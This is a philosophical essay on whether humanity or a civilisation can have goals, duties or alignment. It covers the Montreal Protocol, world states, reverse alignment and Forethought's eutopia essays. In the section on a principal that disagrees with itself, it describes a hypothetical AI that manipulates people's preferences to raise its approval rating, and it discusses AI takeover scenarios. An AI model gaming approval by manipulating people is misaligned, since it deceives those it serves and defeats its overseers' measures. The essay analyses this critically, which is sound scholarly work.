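People often describe the eradication of smallpox as something humanity set out to do. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, adopted the aim in 1959 after a Soviet proposal, and narrowly approved the budget for an intensified campaign in 1966. WHO staff coordinated the campaign, and national health workers did most of the work. They started with mass vaccination, but increasingly turned to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

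This change of method is the kind of flexibility that Pettit requires of a group agent, so it is reasonable to say that the WHO had the goal of eradicating smallpox. Attributing the goal to humanity is harder. Most people had no part in the decision, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine while secretly developing the virus as a weapon. Since eradication, governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the last known stocks of the virus, which the United States and Russia keep.

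Protecting the ozone layer is a better candidate. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. If the members cannot reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

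The treaty's members therefore have a decision procedure, binding commitments and some ability to correct failures. They arguably form a group agent that includes every state but has a narrow purpose. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the members did not agree to phase these down until 2016. The same states also belong to the WHO and many other bodies. Like Tuomela's John and Jane, the world's states can form several group agents without forming one that weighs all their aims against one another.

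### Obligations without an agent

Many people think humanity has duties, whether or not it has goals. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for instance, holds that humanity has an obligation to find ways of living together that give everyone a decent life. *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (Wringe, 2014) supports this view with the example of someone starving in a failed state. The neighbours may be starving too, the state can't help, and no particular foreigner seems to have a duty to help. But if the person has a right to food, somebody must have a duty to provide it. Wringe concludes that the duty falls on humanity, the "obligation-bearer of last resort".

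Holly Lawford-Smith argues that only agents can have duties, because nobody can have a duty to do something they cannot do. Being able to do something requires being able to try and being reasonably likely to succeed, and she holds that only agents can try. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe (2018) assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is not an agent, but replies that people can do things together without forming an agent. Suppose a boat is sinking near the shore, and it will stay afloat if the passengers who can swim jump out. If the swimmers stay on board and the others drown, the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying that there was no time to set up a decision procedure.

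Stephanie Collins agrees that unorganised groups have abilities, but denies that this is enough for them to have duties. Collins argues in *Precis of Group Duties* that fulfilling a duty means acting for the reasons that justify it, which requires the ability to make decisions. Humanity lacks this ability, so it has no duties. In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins points out that even the weather can produce outcomes. The duties people attribute to humanity are really duties of individuals to respond to one another in ways that promote a good outcome, sometimes by helping to create an organisation that can act.

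Schwenkenbecher takes a middle position in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, arguing that individuals in an unorganised group can hold a duty jointly. But according to Wringe, Schwenkenbecher excludes humanity as a whole because its members cannot coordinate well enough.

Wringe and Collins would often give individuals similar advice, since Wringe also thinks that humanity's obligations require people to promote institutions that could meet those obligations. But if everyone has done all that we could reasonably ask and people still starve, Wringe can say that humanity has failed to meet an obligation, while for Collins nobody has broken a duty. In support of his view, Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that people can appropriately feel collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided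 they could have formed an agent to prevent it.

Collins has a good answer to the example of the starving person, because everyone's duty to help organise a response could correspond to that person's right to food. But an obligation is not a goal, so even if Wringe is right, humanity could be obliged to end hunger without trying to achieve anything.

### A world state or a singleton

Humanity might still become an agent. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that people and states struggle for recognition from one another, while better weapons make it ever more costly to pursue that struggle by force. Wendt expects this to end in a world state, which would require three changes:

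1. States stop regarding one another as physical threats and settle their disputes peacefully.
2. They treat an attack on one as an attack on all.
3. They accept a common authority that can make binding decisions about the use of force.

Such a state could be quite decentralised. Countries could keep their armies, cultures and local politics, and the state would not need a single ruler. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

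Wendt cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 today, as evidence of a long-term trend. The recent trend is less favourable to his theory, since UN membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will. Wendt's theory allows people to choose how they reach the final outcome but not whether they reach it. This makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can treat any setback as temporary.

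In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a broader concept, the *singleton*, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually. It could prevent arms races, but if it became oppressive or stagnant, there would be no better-run states for people to flee to or learn from.

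A singleton would not necessarily give humanity a goal. If a dictator or a machine ruled the world, the goal might belong only to the ruler, which is the problem Pettit found with Hobbes's single spokesperson. A universal moral code would belong to everyone, but unless people could revise it together, they would be more like ants following fixed rules than like a firm. A world republic is a much stronger candidate for giving humanity goals, because its citizens would have a procedure for forming and changing its aims.

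### The character of a civilisation

Sandberg thinks humanity can have a character and even virtues long before it becomes fully autonomous. He tentatively defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilisation that produces good outcomes or is good in itself. For example, science can correct its mistakes even though individual scientists remain biased. A patient civilisation has institutions that stop people from using up resources too soon, although this may leave people alive today worse off. The reasons for a civilisation's behaviour matter too, so a world at peace only because everyone fears nuclear war does not have the virtue of peacefulness.

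Sandberg holds that virtue requires some collective agency, including shared deliberation. One objection is that history follows general laws whatever people intend, just as the pressure of a gas does not depend on exactly how its molecules collide. Sandberg replies that small events can have global effects. For instance, a single meeting at Bretton Woods in 1944 set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Sandberg compares this to an earthquake that starts when one grain of crystal slips.

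Comparing history to an earthquake supports the claim that its course is not fixed, but not the claim that a civilisation chooses that course, since nothing chooses an earthquake. We can more safely understand a civilisation's character as a stable tendency. For example, we can call a civilisation impatient because its elections and markets reward quick results, without supposing that it wants anything.

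### A principal that disagrees with itself

Humanity's lack of a common goal makes it harder to align AI with humanity. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish between aligning an AI system with its operator's goals and aligning it with society's goals. But a society's members disagree. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group uses a simple model of a principal with such internal disagreement, made up of parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world and a rule for combining the wants. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that it is then unclear what "what the whole wants" means.

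Suppose three equally populous regions can have an AI cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They agree about what each amount of cooling would do. The table shows how well off each region would be on a common scale.

| | North | Middle | Tropics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Slight cooling | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Strong cooling | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |

If the AI follows the majority, it will not cool the planet, because the North and the Middle prefer no cooling. If it maximises total welfare, it will choose strong cooling. If it puts the worst-off region first, it will choose slight cooling. Its developers could describe any of these policies as aligned with the whole.

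Now suppose that the AI follows the majority and its developers reward it for public approval. At first, two thirds of people approve. If the AI persuades people in the Tropics that they don't mind the heat, approval rises to 100 per cent, although nobody is cooler. The Prague group thinks that, under some definitions of alignment, an AI would probably have a reason to make its principal more uniform. *The self-unalignment problem* adds that a clever system could learn how the parts and the rule interact, and change that interaction to win more approval.

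Developers could remove this incentive by judging the AI only by what people wanted before it influenced them. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the AI arranged for people in the North to hear from people who live in the Tropics, and the Northerners came to care more about the Tropics as a result, the AI would get no credit. A better standard would have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, which approval ratings cannot do.

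### Serving people who differ

Civilisational alignment can mean that a society's main institutions, taken together, serve the people who live under them, even though those people want different things. This does not require civilisation itself to have a goal.

In the cooling example, the institution could be a treaty. Suppose the Tropics pays each of the other regions enough to make it 4 units better off, at a cost to itself of 8 units, in return for strong cooling. The regions end up with 7, 7 and 2, so all three do better than with no cooling, and none has to adopt another's goals. They do need a way to make sure everyone keeps the agreement.

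The treaty may still be unfair. The Tropics started as the worst-off region and remains so after paying the other two, which may have caused most of the warming. So besides asking whether institutions leave everyone better off than they would be without an agreement, we need to ask how the institutions divide the gains and whether people with little bargaining power can get the terms changed.

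## Must a whole civilisation be aligned for its future to go well?

A treaty that serves three regions with different wants would be a small piece of civilisational alignment. Some people who work on AI make the much larger claim that powerful AI will turn out badly unless a civilisation's main institutions serve its people, even if engineers learn to control the AI. This claim has several versions, and different evidence would count against each. "Badly" might mean that everyone dies, or only that life never becomes as good as it could. Better institutions might be required or merely useful, and they might or might not have to come before the AI.

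| Claim about civilisational alignment | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Necessary for survival | A badly aligned civilisation survives powerful AI |
| Necessary for a future near the best possible | A badly aligned civilisation reaches such a future anyway |
| Sufficient for a good future | A civilisation serves its people well and its future still goes badly |
| Helpful | Well-aligned civilisations do no better on average |
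| Must come before aligned AI | Institutions catch up afterwards and still prevent the worst harms |

Alignment comes in degrees, so anyone who calls it necessary has to specify how much is necessary. By a weak standard, a civilisation is aligned if most people have enough to eat and governments avoid nuclear war, and hardly anyone would deny that a good future requires this much. No civilisation has ever met the stricter standard of giving every person a fair say.

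Nuclear weapons offer a partial test of the claim about survival. Rival states have had them since 1949, and some have served their people very badly, but none has started a nuclear war. So a civilisation can survive a dangerous technology for decades without being well aligned. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single history in which nuclear war was narrowly avoided several times, and such a war might have left nobody to study it.

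### Alignment interfaces

An alignment interface is a point where two systems with different goals meet. The idea suggests a way that poorly aligned institutions could make AI more dangerous. Researchers usually work on one interface and set the others aside. For example, they try to align the first very powerful AI with its developers and assume that it will then deal well with politics. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group thinks this approach may fail because the problems at different interfaces affect one another.

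Suppose two states are competing for military advantage, and one presses a developer to release its AI early. If the developer cuts its safety tests from six months to one, the conflict between the states can lead to a flaw in the AI. An AI can also affect politics. The Prague group gives the example of a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. Even if it did exactly what its developers wanted, it could change politics within and between countries, and so change the rules under which developers build the next system.

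The Prague group named Andrew Critch and David Krueger's work as one of the closest to its own approach. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), they sorted the ways people delegate work to AI by the number of people and AI systems involved. In the simplest case, one person instructs one AI. In the most complicated, many people with different interests instruct many AIs, as in the public-goods game where four faithful agents left all their principals worse off. Critch and Krueger expected the world to move towards the complicated case, so solving the simple one would leave serious risks in place.

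### Is one interface far harder than the rest?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, objected to this picture in a 2022 comment on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement. He considered the interface between developers and a single AI far harder and more lethal than any other, and different in kind. Stopping an employee from selling a laboratory's code to a foreign government, for example, takes none of the skills needed to build a very intelligent machine that doesn't kill everyone, he argued. He thought that nobody had a workable plan for building such a machine, and that people were turning to politics because it looked easier. He conceded that good governance could leave the world better placed to use an unexpected technical breakthrough.

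Kulveit replied that Yudkowsky imagined sharp boundaries, with AI systems either too weak to help with alignment or strong enough to kill us. Kulveit expected mostly continuous change, with politics and everyday life becoming strange well before any AI could take over. AI systems would do some of the alignment research, and governments and the public would try to influence it. Even the most powerful system would remain weaker than the rest of the world combined, so the task would be to keep a whole ecosystem of AIs and institutions from producing a single AI that could overpower everyone. Kulveit understood Yudkowsky to hope that the leading team would align its AI and use it to stop all the others, and called this implausible and dangerous.

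A commenter who had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky did answered that continuity was not the crux. Another pointed out that Kulveit had combined three assumptions that need not stand or fall together:

- AI models that behave very differently are also very different inside.
- AI will become powerful slowly.
- Some AI will be weak enough to be safe and still able to help substantially with alignment.

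This is a strong criticism. AI could improve slowly for ten years without anyone finding out how to make it safe, and the extra time would help only if researchers used it well.

Kulveit was right that governments would get involved early. Weyl, Evans and White (2026) recount in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both for every customer. The relation between a state and a firm determined who could use the models, but the order did not change how safe the models themselves were.

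Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the idea that the interfaces pose similar problems. It does not show that the problems are independent, because problems that need different skills can still affect one another. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of aligning a powerful AI if states are racing and a 30 per cent chance if they have agreed to slow down. An agreement would triple the chance of success but would be neither necessary nor sufficient, since the developer could succeed without one and would still fail 70 per cent of the time with one. Someone who accepted these numbers could agree with Yudkowsky that the technical problem is harder and still choose a career in diplomacy.

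### Reverse alignment

Weyl and colleagues, writing with the support of a 23-member coalition from research, industry, government and civil society, argue that a perfectly aligned AI could still cause serious harm in a society unprepared for it. They call the neglected half of the problem *reverse alignment*: redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits widely. Full-stack alignment covers AI and institutions together, whereas reverse alignment concerns the human side. They expect three kinds of failure if nobody does this work:

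1. Productivity without prosperity: firms reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so the gains never reach most of them.
2. Execution without verification: AI makes text, images and code so cheap that people cannot check what it produces or hold anyone accountable for it.
3. Capacity without constraint: governments and large organisations become much more capable, while courts, appeals and civil liberties stay as they were.

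The last and least obvious failure is that AI could make it easier for a government to harass its critics. Today a government has to pay investigators and lawyers to build each case, and it can pursue only so many at once. These costs screen out many baseless or vengeful prosecutions, though nobody designed them to. AI could remove these costs while also overwhelming the courts with plausible-looking filings. Weyl and colleagues suggest permanent records of how officials used AI in each decision, and free legal AI that ordinary people could use to contest those decisions quickly.

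In all three cases the AI may be doing exactly what its operator wants, so the argument is good reason to think that aligned AI is not sufficient for a good future. It is much weaker support for the claim that civilisational alignment is necessary for survival, since people could survive poverty, unreliable information and an overbearing government.

### What can five precedents show?

Weyl and colleagues go further and call such investments "prerequisites" for a new technology's success, citing the economist Carlota Perez. They offer five precedents.

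| Precedent | Institutional response | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialisation in the United States | Antitrust enforcement, regulatory agencies, direct election of senators | Decades after the factories and railways |
| The world economy between the wars | The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank | After the Great Depression and near the end of a second world war |
| ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet | Open procedures for agreeing technical standards | Alongside the technology |
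| India Stack, a set of public digital services | Shared systems for identity and payments | The technology and the institution were largely the same thing |
| Digital democracy in Taiwan | Online consultation and crowdsourced fact-checking | Mostly after mass protests in 2014 |

A list of successes cannot show that reform is necessary. For that, we would also need to check that societies that adopted the same technologies without reforming failed. To show that reform is sufficient, we would need to know how often reformers failed. Weyl and colleagues mention one group of reformers, the "smart city" coalitions of the past decade or so, most of which struggled to deliver what they had promised. They also admit that India Stack did harm. It gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services, but when its identity checks failed, some of the poorest people lost food rations and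 pensions.

Economic research provides better evidence than the list. Weyl and colleagues cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who found that technologies with many uses create broad value only after heavy investment in new skills and ways of working. Factories, for instance, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more from rearranging the work around many small ones. But factory owners could make that change for profit, so the example shows that organisations have to adapt without showing that a whole civilisation has to serve its people first.

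The timing in the table also counts against the strictest version of the thesis. The United States was already a leading industrial power when it introduced the direct election of senators in 1913. Most of these reforms came after the damage they repaired, which in the case of the world economy was enormous. Anyone who thinks that institutions must be ready before powerful AI arrives must therefore also assume that some of AI's harms will be irreparable. Extinction would be, and a permanent dictatorship might be.

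### Before AI or alongside it?

Weyl and colleagues themselves say that earlier adaptations took decades and that AI is now advancing much faster than institutions. If both points are right, good institutions can come first only if somebody delays the AI.

Participants in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026 disagreed about when a pause in AI development would be most useful. One argued for pausing immediately, since each month without a pause uses up chances to improve the transition, such as finding out how to make AI a competent and critical adviser on moral questions. Another preferred an international pause starting in about two years, because AI would by then be able to help with such problems, which might make the pause ten times as valuable. They conceded, however, that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely.

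The case for waiting depends on the help being trustworthy. An AI that gives people the moral advice they want to hear would speed up the wrong kind of research, and this may be hard to notice in a field where people disagree about what good reasoning looks like. Either pause also requires rival states to make and keep an agreement. A civilisation that could do so would already have solved a good part of the alignment problem between states, so "institutions first" partly relies on abilities we don't yet have.

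### How good is "well"?

So far "well" has mostly meant avoiding disaster. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set a much higher standard in a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation. One essay, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent.

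These percentages are defined using gambles. A guaranteed future is worth half as much as eutopia if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if we survive, will on average achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if we survive, without changing our chance of survival, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

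The calculation depends on the 10 per cent, which many people will find far too low. Forethought's essay defends such pessimism by imagining a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, in a world without war or environmental destruction. This is roughly what complete success at civilisational alignment would look like. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could still miss most of what is possible:

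- People might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear.
- They might maximise pleasure when knowledge and friendship also matter, or the reverse.
- They might settle one solar system when a galaxy could hold billions of times as many good lives.

If they are right, serving the people who live under a civilisation's institutions is not enough for a near-best future, because much of the value depends on beings who don't yet exist or have no say.

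Whether aligning a civilisation is enough for its future to go well depends heavily on one's moral view. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a view "easygoing" if it regards many futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it doesn't. Someone who thinks that value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives has to hold a fussy view, because a future that leaves most galaxies unused would contain far fewer happy lives than it could. Someone who mainly wants people to be free, safe and content may be satisfied with the common-sense utopia, in which case civilisational alignment is close to enough.

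*No Easy Eutopia* also suggests treating the future's value as a product of many factors, so that a single bad flaw can ruin it. Ten factors at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, but a hundred give about 0.00003, and nobody knows how many factors there are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that hundreds of factors could make improving the future look astronomically more important than surviving. It also objects that a product of numbers between zero and one can never be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than none. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse replied to a similar complaint that the series left out such futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. The omission still matters here because, if terrible futures are a real possibility, preventing them may be a better reason to reform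 institutions than reaching the last 90 per cent.

### Agreement or bargaining?

A civilisation might reach a narrow target because nearly everyone comes to hold the right values and acts on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this is unlikely. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, someone who values pleasure and someone who values having their desires satisfied may favour completely different lives. Small differences in values may then matter more, just as two people walking in slightly different directions get farther apart the further they go.

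Past moral progress offers limited reassurance, because much of it came from oppressed groups who organised on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can't do that, and neither could digital beings whose makers had trained them to enjoy servitude. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

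*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the same essay, presents bargaining as the most likely route to a near-best future. People who disagree can often each get most of what they want, as the three regions did with their treaty. How much they gain depends on what they want. The table shows invented figures for two equally powerful groups dividing a large part of the universe.

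| What the groups want | Arrangement | Share of its ideal each gets |
|---|---|---|
| One wants wild nature on Earth, the other joyful lives anywhere | The first gets Earth, the second everything else | Nearly 100% |
| One wants bliss, the other wisdom | They build a society that is both blissful and wise | 90% |
| Each wants to use everything to worship its own god | They divide it equally | 50% |

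The last case worries MacAskill and Moorhouse most. Very rich groups may have satisfied all their modest wants and care only about having more, which leaves little to trade. Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Finally, a majority might ban something that a minority values above everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to bans on psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might consider some of the best things money can buy.

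Bargaining therefore removes the need for shared values but increases the need for institutions that enforce agreements, stop extortion and protect minorities. Power also has to be spread widely enough for good values to be represented at all. The commenter OscarD questioned this last point, since a small ruling group chosen at random is more likely to contain nobody with the right values but also more likely to consist mostly of people who have them. MacAskill agreed that the argument depends on how much a small share of power can achieve. Suppose 1 per cent of people have the right values, and 1 per cent of the world's power is enough to secure half of the possible value through trade. If power is spread evenly, half of the possible value is achieved. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a 1 per cent chance of achieving all of it and a 99 per cent chance of achieving none, for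 an average of 1 per cent.

Even on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, civilisational alignment is not strictly necessary, because a dictator who happened to have the right values could in principle produce a near-best future without good institutions. But relying on getting such a dictator would be very risky. MacAskill estimates that the future, if we survive, will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of what it could, leaving aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

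### Improving the ship

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small, distant island. A critic in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* proposed improving the ship instead, so that society moves reliably towards better waters from wherever it is. The critic accepted that this would probably never reach the island, but noted that MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect to reach it either. Aiming for the island and missing may achieve nothing, whereas better institutions do some good along the way. The critic found similar arguments in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, where the philosopher Gerald Gaus warns against letting a picture of the perfect society guide reform.

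The two sides may be closer in practice than the metaphor suggests. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill wants to steer towards "viatopia", an interim state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future, rather than towards a particular ideal. Viatopia is thus a kind of well-built ship. The two sides would still disagree about reforms that improve life now but rule out something much better later, such as creating a prosperous world government that nobody can ever amend. The critic might accept such a government if it was good and stable enough, while MacAskill would have strong reasons to refuse.

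### Progress in badly aligned societies

Humanity has become vastly richer over the past few centuries although, as Forethought points out, very few people were trying to enrich humanity. People were mostly trying to enrich themselves and their families, often under governments that served hardly anyone. Life expectancy in China rose from roughly 40 years around 1950 to about 65 in 1980, under a government that also caused a famine in which tens of millions of people died. These cases show that people's lives can improve greatly without civilisational alignment. They don't show that alignment was unimportant, since a government accountable to its people would have found it much harder to ignore the famine.

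How much progress there has been also depends on whose welfare counts. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Even if this comparison is wrong, a society can get better at serving everyone with money or a vote while doing increasing harm to those with neither. Past progress is therefore good evidence against predictions of collapse, but weak evidence that the future will be close to as good as it could be.

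### The danger of uniformity

Trying to align a whole civilisation could do harm if the people in charge mistake agreement for alignment. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Britain used similar pressure to make other countries abolish the slave trade. Pressure can change what people sincerely believe, sometimes for the better, but we can't tell from the resulting agreement whether anyone found a good argument.

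Gentler methods carry a milder form of the risk. Taiwan's online consultations used Pol.is, a program that groups participants by their opinions and looks for statements that win support across the groups. Weyl and colleagues recommend such tools for finding common ground without suppressing real disagreement. The tools are well suited to breaking a deadlock, but in the eighteenth century, a system that promoted only statements with support on all sides would probably have ranked the abolition of slavery very low. Participants at an event described in RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* raised a related concern, that an AI speaking for people in a consultation might not represent their views faithfully. A few wanted to organise politically without any advanced computing.

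Institutions could also serve people's present values so well that those values never change. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Institutions perfectly aligned with what people wanted at the time could have preserved these practices. The comment thread *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* discusses the proposal that AI developers should avoid locking in "the particular moral opinions of humanity today". One commenter asked what it could mean for a future to be great "on its own terms", if not by human standards. That is a fair question, but we can build institutions that are able to correct mistakes, as scientists do, without knowing in advance what the mistakes are.

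Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open by preventing autocracy and delaying events that would force civilisation onto a single path. Keeping options open can also require making some rules hard to change. A constitution that allows a majority to abolish elections may lose its means of correcting later errors, so its drafters have good reason to make elections hard to abolish. People also disagree about how much change to allow. Moorhouse contrasts those who want the future to remain recognisably human with those who expect the best futures to be radically different from anything we now value, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. A rule that humans must always have the final say would protect against the outcome the first group most fears, but it might rule out the future the second group thinks best.
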